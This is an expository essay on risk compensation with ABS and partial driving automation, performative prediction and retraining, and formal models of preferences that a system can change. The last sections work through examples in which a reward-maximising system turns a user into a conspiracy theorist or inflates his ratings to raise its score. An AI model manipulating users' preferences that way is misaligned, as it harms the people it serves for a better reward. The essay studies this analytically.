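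Kahane and Dang had far more data, from 1995 to 2007. They compared cars of the same models with and without ABS. As a control, they used crashes that brakes could hardly affect, such as being hit while stationary. Their results for cars were as follows:

| Type of crash | Change in fatal crashes with ABS | Change in all crashes with ABS |
|---|---|---|
| All types | −1% | −6% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +1% |
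| Hitting another vehicle, driver at fault | −4% | −17% |
| The same, on wet, snowy or icy roads | −12% | −37% |

The 6% fall and all the changes of 9% or more are statistically significant. Light trucks and vans had 8% fewer crashes overall, also with almost no change in fatal crashes. The null result of the Munich taxi trial has therefore held for fatal crashes, which the trial was too small to study, but not for crashes in general.

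If the German forecast is the engineering change in Evans's formula, a 6% fall gives an f of between −0.4 and −0.6, so drivers offset about half of the expected benefit. This figure is rough, because the forecast was for severe crashes in another country and may have been too high. Much of the benefit depends on drivers steering round an obstacle while they brake. Färber and colleagues describe a German experiment with 77 drivers who were new to ABS. Most only braked, even when they knew that they also had to steer to avoid a collision. An engineer who expects drivers to steer will overestimate the benefit, and the shortfall will look like risk compensation.

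For fatal crashes f is close to −1, but this does not support homeostasis much either. Drivers experience minor crashes far more often than fatal ones, so a process that works by feedback should restore the rate of minor crashes first, yet that rate fell. The total number of fatal crashes barely changed because two large changes cancelled out. Cars with ABS killed 13% fewer pedestrians and cyclists (a figure that includes a few collisions with animals), but they ran off the road more often. Peltzman had expected safety equipment to protect people in cars at the expense of those outside, but ABS seems to have done the opposite.

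Nobody has fully explained the crashes off the road. In the early 1990s, fatal crashes of this kind were 28% more common in cars with ABS, about three times the later increase. Many owners did not know how to use the system and pumped the pedal, as they had learned to do with ordinary brakes, or took their foot off when it began to vibrate. In 1995 NHTSA, carmakers and insurers started a campaign with the slogan "Stomp, stay, and steer". Kahane and Dang also cite an analysis by Harless and Hoffer, who found that in 1993–95 drinking drivers had 64% more fatal crashes than expected in cars with ABS, while sober drivers had 11% fewer. By 1996–98 the increase among drinking drivers had disappeared. But some people may never have learned. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, reported more accidents among older men and women in cars with ABS, even when they knew about the system, and suggested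 that physical strength might be part of the reason.

A researcher who measured the effect of ABS in 1993 would have badly misjudged the size of this problem in later years. Drivers were responding to the new brakes, but much of their behaviour was confusion, which lessened with practice and instruction. Risk compensation would more likely have grown as drivers came to trust the brakes.

### Did drivers go faster?

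Evans asked a few hundred people, at talks and among his acquaintances, whether ABS had changed their driving. Many were sure that it sometimes made them drive faster, and nobody was sure that it ever made them drive slower. Evans himself drove faster on slushy roads with ABS. He therefore thinks that ABS inevitably raises average speed, though perhaps only slightly.

Direct measurements are less clear. In test-track experiments, drivers with ABS chose higher speeds, and in a Norwegian study of 213 taxis, drivers with ABS followed other vehicles more closely. In Oregon, owners of General Motors models with ABS had 18% more speeding convictions, relative to other offences, than owners of the earlier versions. But the cars with ABS were also a year newer, and Evans warns against giving this result much weight. NHTSA measured speeds from the roadside and found slightly higher averages for cars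 with ABS at each site, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The agency's simulator and on-road research, which Kahane and Dang summarise, found little sign that ABS made drivers more aggressive. The evidence is consistent with an increase of about 1% in average speed, which would be very hard to detect in traffic but could still matter for crashes such as rollovers.

Evans also describes how drivers could speed up without deciding to take more risk. Someone who makes an emergency stop on snow without ABS may skid, get a fright and drive more slowly next time. With ABS the car stays under control, so the driver concludes that the speed was fine. Such emergencies are rare, so drivers could take years to learn from them.

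Some drivers told Evans that without ABS they would have stayed at home in bad weather. If they now drive more and crash as often as before, they benefit from the extra trips, but crash totals don't measure that benefit. Someone who finds an AI assistant reliable and starts asking it harder questions may benefit in the same way, even if the share of bad answers stays the same.

### A month in a borrowed Volvo

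ABS works only when the driver brakes. Partial automation steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches while the driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over. It combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead, with lane centring. The main worry is automation complacency, or paying less attention to a task because an automatic system usually handles it. Complacency can develop without a change in speed or a crash, so researchers have to watch the driver.

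*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Twenty-nine Boston-area commuters each borrowed a 2017 Volvo for four weeks and drove it as they would their own car. Cameras recorded what they did with their hands. The researchers analysed about 8,600 miles on motorways and similar roads, and counted drivers as distracted when they were, for example, using a phone, eating, grooming or adjusting the car's controls.

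Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B between the two and group C after both. The table gives the percentage of driving time each group spent distracted, with and without Volvo's partial automation, Pilot Assist.

| Group | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
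|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 |

In their first fortnight, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. In the second fortnight they were more distracted with it, as one would expect if people watch a new system carefully at first and relax once they trust it. Group C was distracted for about a third of the time from the beginning.

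These figures come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total and group B for 36 minutes, so the rise in both groups is based on about 20 minutes of distracted driving. In group B, the odds of distraction were 4.4 times as high in the second fortnight as in the first, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.2 to 15.8. In group A, the overall increase could be due to chance, though eating, grooming and similar activities clearly increased, as did driving with both hands off the wheel.

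Use of Pilot Assist in these two groups also fell from 4 hours in the first half to about 1.6 in the second. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers tried it cautiously and then stopped using it. If so, a larger share of the later data comes from drivers who trusted it, and average distraction could rise even if no driver became less careful.

Three changes could explain why group C was different. These drivers had the newer software, the researchers had started recruiting people who drove more on motorways, and the training now stressed the benefits of the automation and included a demonstration. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), suggests that frequent motorway driving, where the system works best, may have led people to relax sooner. That is plausible, but with nine drivers and all three changes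 made at once, nobody can separate the causes. Not all studies have found that drivers relax. Reagan and colleagues cite one in which drivers had a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it, even after six weeks of practice.

### What the Tesla drivers learned

A second study by IIHS and MIT examined the safeguard against complacency. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on 14 people, all new to partial automation, who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered just over 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only through a steering-wheel sensor that detected turning force. If the sensor detected none for a short time, the car showed a reminder, which the driver could clear by nudging the wheel, tapping the indicator stalk or turning a dial. Otherwise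 the car gave louder and more urgent warnings, then slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers also cleared the reminders faster. Someone who looked only at the escalated warnings would conclude that the safeguard was working better each week.

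The video, however, showed that around the reminders, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They also let go of the wheel sooner and sooner after a reminder stopped. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to respond, and how little they then had to do. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that if drivers are taught that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that.

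This could happen without drivers intending to cheat. About half the warnings went to drivers who already had at least one hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough for the sensor to register. Nudging the wheel was a sensible response to these false alarms, but it also taught the drivers that the car required only a nudge. Users of an assistant could similarly learn to give a thumbs up to stop it asking for feedback. The developer would then see more approval but know less about what users thought.

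A few drivers may have produced much of the fall in escalated warnings. There were only 72 such warnings in the whole study, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 that ended in a lockout. The rise in inattention around the reminders is more informative, because the researchers measured it from video, independently of the sensor that the drivers were learning to satisfy.

### Hands, eyes and crashes

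One proposed remedy is shared steering, which lets drivers steer a little without switching off the lane centring. If steering disengages the system, drivers have a reason to keep their hands still. Volvo's updates allowed more shared steering, and the second also made the reminder to hold the wheel more insistent. Group C then took both hands off the wheel for an average of about 4 seconds at a time, compared with 11 for group A in its second fortnight. Volvo's representatives said this was in line with what they had intended.

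But drivers can hold the wheel without watching the road. Group B's drivers hardly ever took both hands off the wheel while using Pilot Assist, yet in the second fortnight they spent 24% of that time on activities such as eating and grooming. Reagan and colleagues recommend combining shared steering with monitoring both eyes and hands. That seems sensible because drivers would find it harder to pass an eye check without looking at the road, though they may learn to look ahead while thinking about something else.

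It is still unclear how much this affects crashes. Features meant to prevent crashes, such as automatic emergency braking, have repeatedly been associated with lower crash rates. Reagan and colleagues found that no such association had been demonstrated for partial automation, which carmakers offer mostly for comfort. Federal investigators named inattention as a major factor in several fatal crashes involving partial automation, but those crashes are not representative, and only about 4% of vehicles registered in the United States in 2022 had both adaptive cruise control and lane centring.

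A distracted driver should be safer with the system on than off, so the net effect depends on how much more often drivers become distracted. Group C was distracted about twice as much of the time with Pilot Assist as without it. If every distracted minute carried the same risk, the system would have to halve that risk to keep the total harm from distraction unchanged. The researchers did not measure whether the system reduces the risk by that much.

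### When to measure

Reagan and colleagues would have reported that groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist if they had stopped after two weeks, but by the end of their four-week trial the result had reversed. Four weeks may also be too short, since distraction in these groups could have kept rising or settled down afterwards. With ABS, the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes took years to shrink. Researchers need to measure repeatedly until the results stop changing, and drivers need to use the system enough near the end for the last measurements to be reliable.

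They also need a comparison group that does not have the system. The Volvo drivers served as their own comparison when they drove without automation, but those in groups A and C also became more distracted during that driving, perhaps because they were getting used to the car or forgetting about the cameras. In group A, this general change could account for some of the apparent response to Pilot Assist. The Munich trial had a randomly assigned comparison group but did not follow behaviour from the drivers' first weeks. A later four-week trial of AI assistants combined random assignment with repeated measurement.

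The people and cars in these studies also limit how far the results apply. The Volvo drivers were volunteers, mostly well educated, who drove borrowed cars. Owners who have paid for a system may use it differently. The software dates from 2020 or earlier, and newer systems may change lanes by themselves or handle junctions. By the time researchers have followed people long enough to see how they adapt, the version they studied may be out of date.

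Volvo changed its software twice in less than three years, but researchers could still separate the drivers by version. A developer who retrains an assistant every few weeks may release a new version while people are still adapting to the previous one, having trained the new version on their behaviour during that adaptation.

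## The mathematics of retraining on data the model has changed

Forecasters worried about predictions that change their own outcomes long before anyone trained a model on clicks. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because people would act on any forecast they trusted and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes the 1954 reply by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. Simon considered an election forecast that leads some voters to back the leader or the underdog. If the actual result changes smoothly with the forecast, a plot of the result against the forecast must cross the diagonal where the two are equal, so at least one forecast comes true after everyone has read it.

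The argument doesn't show how to find that forecast or whether publishing it would be good for anyone. Retraining is one way to look for it.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought the problem into machine learning with a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. Their main device is the distribution map, D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For any model, the map gives the data that people would produce if the developer deployed it. The performative risk of a model is its average error on that data:

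PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), for data z drawn from D(θ)

Performative risk is harder to minimise than an ordinary error because changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that the first model's deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each model's error measured on the data that its own deployment would produce.

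Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Let the coin be a person deciding whether to watch a recommended video, which is either a comedy (X = +1) or a documentary (X = −1). The model predicts that the chance of watching is ½ + θX, and the actual chance is

½ + μX + εθX

Here μ is the person's own taste, and ε is how strongly the model influences what they watch, perhaps through the app giving more prominence to videos the model predicts they will watch. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table uses μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, so without the model's influence the person would watch 70% of comedies and 30% of documentaries.

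| Model | θ | Predicted chance of watching a comedy | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to uninfluenced behaviour | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable model predicts exactly how often the person watches comedies and documentaries. The optimal model exaggerates the difference, yet its error is lower because the exaggeration pushes the person further towards comedies and away from documentaries, which makes their choices easier to predict.

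Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between these two routes to a low error as learning, which fits current data better, and steering, which moves people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. The optimal model has a lower error than the stable model only because deploying it changes the viewer's behaviour. On the data that the stable model produces, the optimal model's error would be 0.197, worse than the stable model's 0.179.

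A developer who refits on old logs would therefore reject the optimal model, while a developer who tests both models on live users and keeps the one with the lower error would choose it. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) lists randomised live tests among the methods that select a model by its error after deployment. Such tests are good practice for most purposes, but a company that runs enough of them can end up steering people without anyone deciding to.

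Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. The developer collects data while the model is in use, fits a new model to it, and sees whether the new model does any better on that data. To check optimality, the developer would have to know how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data the developer sees never contradicts the model, even when a better one exists.

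### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data's sensitivity to the model is smaller than the loss's curvature divided by its smoothness:

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other, as if they were piles of earth. The curvature, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The smoothness constant, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change, so a smoother loss has a smaller β. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains after ten rounds.

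For a model that predicts a single number with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. This means that a change in the prediction must change the outcome by a smaller amount.

Retraining can fail if any part of the condition is missing. Suppose a traffic app predicts how full a road will be, from 0 to 1, and every driver takes the road if the prediction is below one half and avoids it otherwise. A prediction of 0 fills the road, so the retrained model predicts 1, which empties it, and the predictions keep alternating. No stable model exists because the drivers' response jumps at one half, while Simon's argument assumes a smooth response. The optimal prediction is one half, which is always wrong by one half. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example in which the loss has no curvature and the model alternates between two extremes, however weakly it influences the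 data.

When the condition holds, the theorem guarantees that the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. If the model's influence on the data is weak, this distance is small, and retraining is a reasonable substitute for the harder search for the optimal model.

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the condition fails for the models behind assistants. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that needs weaker assumptions because it measures sensitivity to changes in a model's predictions instead of its parameters. For assistants, these theorems are probably best read as a guide to what can go wrong, since nobody has measured the sensitivity ε for an assistant.

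According to the same survey, releasing after every small update works well when a model's influence is weak, but when it is strong, developers need fewer rounds of training data if they gather more responses between releases. Updating a model every five hours, as Cursor has done, therefore works better if each version changes users' behaviour only slightly.

### Retraining towards a stable signal

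These results treat the model's influence as a disturbance that has to stay small. On a video platform it may be the main thing that decides what people watch. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens then, and assumes that the average outcome has two parts:

average outcome = s + b × deployed prediction

The stable signal, s, does not depend on which model is deployed. In Hardt's example, the outcome is the time visitors spend watching a video, and s might reflect the video's quality. The coefficient b measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome, which happens here because the platform gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time.

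With squared error, the best new prediction is the average outcome under the old one. If s = 4 minutes, b = 0.5 and the first prediction is 0, people watch for 4 minutes, so the retrained model predicts 4. The video then gets more prominence, and people watch for 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 minutes. The next predictions are 6, 7 and 7.5, and the gap to 8 halves each time. A prediction of 8 is stable because people then watch for 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8 minutes. In general, the stable prediction is s/(1 − b).

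Half of those 8 minutes come from the model's own influence. But retraining multiplies the stable part by the same amount for every video with the same b, so a video with s = 2 ends at 4 minutes and still ranks below this one. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves rankings but not absolute numbers. Even if 90% of a click came from the display and 10% from the quality of the item, retraining would eventually rank items by quality, though slowly. With b = 0.9, each round closes only a tenth of the remaining gap, so about a tenth of the original gap is left after 22 rounds.

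Retraining is only guaranteed to preserve the ranking if b is the same for all items. Suppose an assistant can give plain answers, with s = 4 and b = 0.2, or flattering ones, with s = 3 and a higher b of 0.5, because people who receive flattery come to expect it. Retraining brings the plain answers to a score of 5 and the flattering ones to 6, so the flattering answers end up ranked higher. Hardt analyses coefficients that differ between items and acknowledges that the stable point then need not lie in the direction of the stable signal.

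If b is negative, predictions tend to be self-defeating. With b = −0.5, successive predictions are 4, 2, 3 and 2.5, and they settle at about 2.67. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives one hospital example for negative b and one for positive b. A model that flags a patient as likely to be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission. A model that predicts death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, so the patient dies and the recorded outcome matches the prediction.

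Similar arithmetic applies to language models trained on text that earlier models wrote, with fresh human text as the stable signal. If a tenth of each round's text is human, the difference between the model's writing and human writing shrinks by a tenth per round. It shrinks far more slowly if developers keep all their old data and add the same mixture each round. Halving the difference then takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. These results also assume that human text stays the same, which it won't if people who use assistants start to write like them.

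### When the influence is too strong

With b = 1.2, each extra minute of predicted viewing produces 1.2 extra minutes of actual viewing. Plain retraining from a prediction of 0 gives predictions of 4, 8.8, 14.6 minutes and so on without limit. Viewers have limited time, so the straight-line formula must fail at some point, but by then the platform is showing the video as prominently as it can.

Hardt's remedy is a penalty on large predictions. The developer minimises the squared error plus δ times the square of the prediction, which divides each new prediction by 1 + δ:

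new prediction = (s + b × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

With δ = 1, the rule becomes 2 + 0.6 × the old prediction. Starting from 0, the model predicts 2, then 3.2, 3.92 and 4.35, and its predictions converge to 5. In general, retraining converges whenever b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge for any fixed b.

The penalised model is stable but inaccurate. When it predicts 5 minutes, people watch for 4 + 1.2 × 5 = 10 minutes. The penalty stabilises the model by making its predictions too low, so the developer has to use them only for ranking or correct them afterwards. Developers usually use penalties of this kind to keep a model from fitting noise in its training data, and a penalty sized for that purpose might be too small to keep retraining stable.

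If only the ranking matters, the developer can rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the right direction for any positive b that is the same for every item, as long as the starting point is not exactly opposite to the stable signal.

### Recovering s and b, and when that fails

A developer can calculate the stable prediction and adopt it without waiting for retraining to settle. In the first example, the predictions up to the second round of retraining are 0, 4 and 6. The steps between them are 4 and 2, so b = 2/4 = 0.5. Since 6 = s + 0.5 × 4, s = 4, and the stable prediction is 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8.

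With a penalty, b is the ratio of the steps multiplied by 1 + δ. The penalised predictions above were 0, 2 and 3.2, so the steps were 2 and 1.2 and their ratio is 0.6. This gives b = 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and s = 2 × (3.2 − 0.6 × 2) = 4. The method therefore works even where plain retraining would diverge. When b differs between items, the developer can do the same calculation for each item.

All of this assumes that s and b stay constant from one round to the next. Suppose the model has no influence, so b = 0, and people watch a new kind of video for 4 minutes in the first round, 6 in the second and 7 in the third only because they are gradually getting used to it. The model's successive predictions would be 0, 4, 6 and 7, as before. The developer would calculate that b is 0.5 and s is 4, and would wrongly attribute half of the eventual viewing to the model.

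More rounds help a little, because if s and b are constant, the next two predictions must be 7.5 and 7.75, and a different figure would mean that something else was changing. But habits often build up quickly and then level off, which gives the same shrinking steps. Hardt notes that, in general, changes in s or b also affect the steps, so the ratio of the steps no longer isolates b.

Perdomo and colleagues' distribution map relies on a related assumption, that deploying the same model always produces the same data. Some of the Volvo drivers violated this assumption by becoming more distracted within a month while their cars' software stayed the same. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions in which the response builds up over time. Retraining can still converge in these, but the developer needs to know more about how people respond.

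A better way to find b is to vary the predictions on purpose. In the same week, the platform could act on a prediction of 4 minutes for half of a video's visitors and 6 minutes for the rest. If the first half watch for 6 minutes on average and the others for 7, then b is (7 − 6)/(6 − 4) = 0.5. A change in fashion would affect both halves equally, so it would cancel out. Without such variation, a platform often can't estimate b from its logs, because when a video always gets the same prediction, the effect of the video can't be separated from the effect of the prediction.

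Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a test for developers who don't know whether their model has any influence. The test replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, reverses the pattern at regular intervals, and checks whether particular kinds of case become more or less common in response. On simulated data, it worked best when each pattern stayed in place for longer. It gave false positives in up to 20% of runs, depending on the settings, and missed more real influence as the deployed model made a larger share of the predictions. Drift from other causes could also obscure the model's effect.

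Deliberately wrong predictions make a service worse for its users. In its investigation of Google, the European Commission had to abandon an experiment on Bing after a week because users noticed the worse results. Short experiments also measure only quick responses. If a recommender changes what people like over a year, a one-week comparison will detect almost none of that change.

### Accuracy and what people want

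The theory of performative prediction is about accuracy, and a developer who wants to serve people's preferences must decide how much accuracy matters. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect the data, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable. In the coin example, the viewer becomes more predictable as their viewing shifts from 70% comedies and 30% documentaries to 80% and 20%, but the developer cannot tell from the lower error whether the viewer is better off.

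The stable signal looks more promising as a measure of what people want, because it leaves out the model's current influence. If an app could remove b from its watch times, it would have a better measure of preference than raw viewing, because it would no longer count the effect of its own promotion of a video as audience enthusiasm.

But s only has to be independent of the deployed model. A misleading headline may attract clicks whatever the ranking, and a tired person may watch one more episode whichever app offers it. Both impulses would count towards s, though many people would rather resist them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) similarly found that a preference model for training AI assistants sometimes favoured replies with the potential to disempower users over available alternatives without it, possibly because people favour such replies in the short term. Subtracting the deployed model's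 influence from the ratings would not remove that short-term preference.

The coefficient b also includes changes that people would welcome. When the student who learned statistics from an assistant becomes a stricter rater, her new taste appears in b or as a drift in s. A developer who removed it would be serving the person she was before the lessons. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, draws a related distinction between gaming a system and improving. An applicant can raise the score that a college's model gives by changing schools to get a higher class rank or by studying harder. Only studying makes the applicant a better student, but the score alone doesn't show which of them happened.

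A developer also can't tell from b how the model affected the data. In the earlier example of an assistant with 100 users, approval rose from 60% to 75% in the second round, and it might reach 81% in the third. For thumbs up and down, Hardt's recursion applies to the log-odds of approval, which would go from 0.41 to 1.10 to about 1.45. The second step is about half the first, so b is about 0.5. Departures alone could produce these figures, though a developer might conclude from them that people are warming to the assistant. If 6 more dissatisfied users followed the first 20, 60 of the remaining 74 would approve, which is also 81%.

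Slow changes in preferences cause a further difficulty. Hardt shows that if s and b drift and then settle, with b staying within the limits above, retraining converges to the model that fits their final values, regardless of where it started. Suppose years of recommendations raise a person's s for some genre from 4 to 6, while b stays at 0.5. The model converges to 12 instead of 8, and the two-step calculation then gives a stable part of 6. That figure is correct, but the developer cannot tell from it that the system produced a third of the "stable" taste. To find out, the developer would need a comparison with people who had not used the system, or a record of what this person wanted before.

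### Why b is not Evans's f

The parameter b and the driver-response parameter f, from Evans's formula for safety changes, both describe how people respond to a technology, but they are different quantities. Evans's f compares a device's total effect, once drivers have finished adapting to it, with the effect an engineer would forecast if drivers didn't respond. The parameter b is the response to one unit of prediction in a single round, and retraining then feeds the result back in.

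The difference between f and b is clearest at −1. An f of −1 is a complete and lasting offset, whereas a b of −1 means that each prediction is followed by an equal movement in the opposite direction. Plain retraining that starts from 0 then alternates between 4 and 0 indefinitely.

For a system that does settle, b can be roughly converted to an equivalent f by counting a rise in the stable part, s, as the engineering change and the eventual rise in the outcome as the actual change. The outcome rises by 1/(1 − b) for every unit of s, so the equivalent f is b/(1 − b). A b of 0.5 doubles the effect, which corresponds to an f of 1, far outside anything Evans found for seat belts. A b of −0.5 reduces the effect by a third. Plain retraining stops converging when b falls to −1, where the equivalent f is only −0.5, so it can never settle at the complete offset that risk homeostasis predicts.

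The two are also hard to estimate for similar reasons. Like Peltzman, a developer who estimates b from successive models has no comparison group, and can mistake a change in people's tastes for the model's influence. But the developer can vary the predictions at random, which nobody could do with a national safety law.

### How far a platform can move people

The strength of the feedback depends partly on who is making the predictions. A traffic forecast that ten people read will not cause a jam. Hardt and colleagues define performative power as the largest average change that a firm could cause in people's data by switching from what it does now to some other action:

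P = maximum over the firm's possible actions of the average distance between each person's current data and their data under that action

The investigator chooses which people, actions and data to consider. For a video app, the data might be the minutes each viewer spends on radical content, and the actions might be a set of alternative rankings. The effect of any one action gives a lower bound on P, so the investigator doesn't have to test every action or know how the firm's algorithm works.

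Performative power limits what a firm can gain from steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that the performative risk of a model fitted to current data exceeds the optimum by at most P times a constant that depends on the loss. A firm with no power therefore can't do better than fitting a model to its current data. In their model of people who respond rationally, a monopoly has the most power, and personalisation increases that power. Outside options reduce a firm's power, which falls to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes. Assistants that remember months of a user's conversations are unlikely to be perfect substitutes, so competition probably reduces this power without removing it.

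Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power in ordinary web searches. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results before the page appeared, without adding or altering any. The extension recorded clicks from September 2023 to January 2024, and the researchers discarded each person's first four days in case the novelty of taking part had affected their behaviour. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

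The top result received 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when it swapped places with the second. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On pages that would normally have a shopping box, the combination of adverts, boxes and a drop of one place reduced its clicks by 66%. The extension assigned the arrangements at random, so the differences are due to the arrangement and not the quality of the pages. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, so other people might respond differently, although the European Commission had found an effect of similar size in British data for a drop of two places.

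Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show how an antitrust investigator might use such figures by imagining a website that gets 80% of its search traffic from Google, 70% of it while the site is among the top two results. With these illustrative shares, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's search traffic. The calculation shows that a firm needs both a strong effect on its own pages and a large share of the traffic to have much power over the site.

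The result the extension put first received the most clicks under every ordering it tried. If a search engine had ranked results by clicks alone, its own data would have confirmed each of these orderings, so all of them were performatively stable. In Hardt's model, by contrast, retraining ends up ranking items by quality. The outcomes differ because an item's boost in that model is proportional to its predicted score, so a small lead brings a small boost. On a search page, the first result gets the whole boost however small its lead, and if the boost is larger than the difference in quality between two results, either of them can stay on top indefinitely.

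Quality still mattered, since Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than other results did when placed there. A search engine could recover this information about quality by occasionally swapping results at random and correcting the clicks for position. But the experiment measured only clicks during a single search, so it doesn't show whether people come to prefer sites they see at the top for years.

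## Formal models of preferences that the system can change

The mathematics of retraining covers changes in people's data, whatever their cause. To ask whether a system should change what someone wants, researchers need a model in which preferences can change. Carroll and colleagues, who described Alice and her junk food, built one by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

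In an ordinary Markov decision process, the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the state changes with known probabilities, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Developers train the system to collect as much reward as possible over a number of steps, called the optimisation horizon. In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person also has a frame of mind, θ, which includes everything that affects how they would rate the system's behaviour: preferences, but also beliefs and moods. Each frame of mind has its own reward function, R_θ, and an action can change the state, the frame of mind or both:

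P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

The same step can have several scores because people have views about times when they will be in a different frame of mind. For example, someone sober may feel strongly about what a friend should let them do when drunk.

Even if the designer treats the frame of mind as one more part of the state, like hunger or the weather, they still have to decide whose rating of each step to use. Carroll and colleagues prove that any such decision turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process. Standard methods then work, but they don't help the designer make that decision.

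### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural frame of mind. His ratings are as follows:

| Bob's frame of mind | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
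| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose developers train the system to maximise the ratings Bob gives at the time. Bob rates the first conspiracy theory −100, because he is still in his natural frame of mind, and each later one 100. Over H steps, constant influence earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and doing nothing earns 10H. Influence earns less than doing nothing over two steps (0 against 20), but more over three (100 against 30) and ten (800 against 100). The system therefore does best by making Bob a conspiracy theorist whenever the horizon exceeds two steps, though he objected at the start.

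If natural Bob rated the first conspiracy theory at −1,000,000 instead of −100, to outweigh anything his later self might say, the later Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she is energised and rates nudges at 100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would at least consider nudging Diana. No formula that uses only the ratings and probabilities can treat the two cases differently, because they are mathematically identical. A rule that does so must use other information, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true.

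### Whose ratings should count

The paper compares eight objectives. The one that made Bob a conspiracy theorist is called real-time reward, and its rationale is that the person living through a moment seems the best judge of it. This objective can also favour influencing Bob when both natural and influenced Bob prefer inaction. Suppose natural Bob rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while influenced Bob rates them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction by 5 points, but over three steps constant inaction scores 15, whereas influencing Bob twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Influenced Bob gives higher marks to everything, and adding up the scores treats his marks and natural Bob's as if they were on the same scale. A developer could get a similar result by making users more generous raters, as employers on the online labour market became.

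Final reward scores every step by the person's ratings at the end, on the grounds that people usually judge better in hindsight. This makes Bob's case worse. After three steps of influence, he rates all three at 100, including the one he hated at the time, so influence scores 300 and inaction scores 30. Influence scores higher even with a horizon of one step, because the only rating that counts comes after it has changed his preferences.

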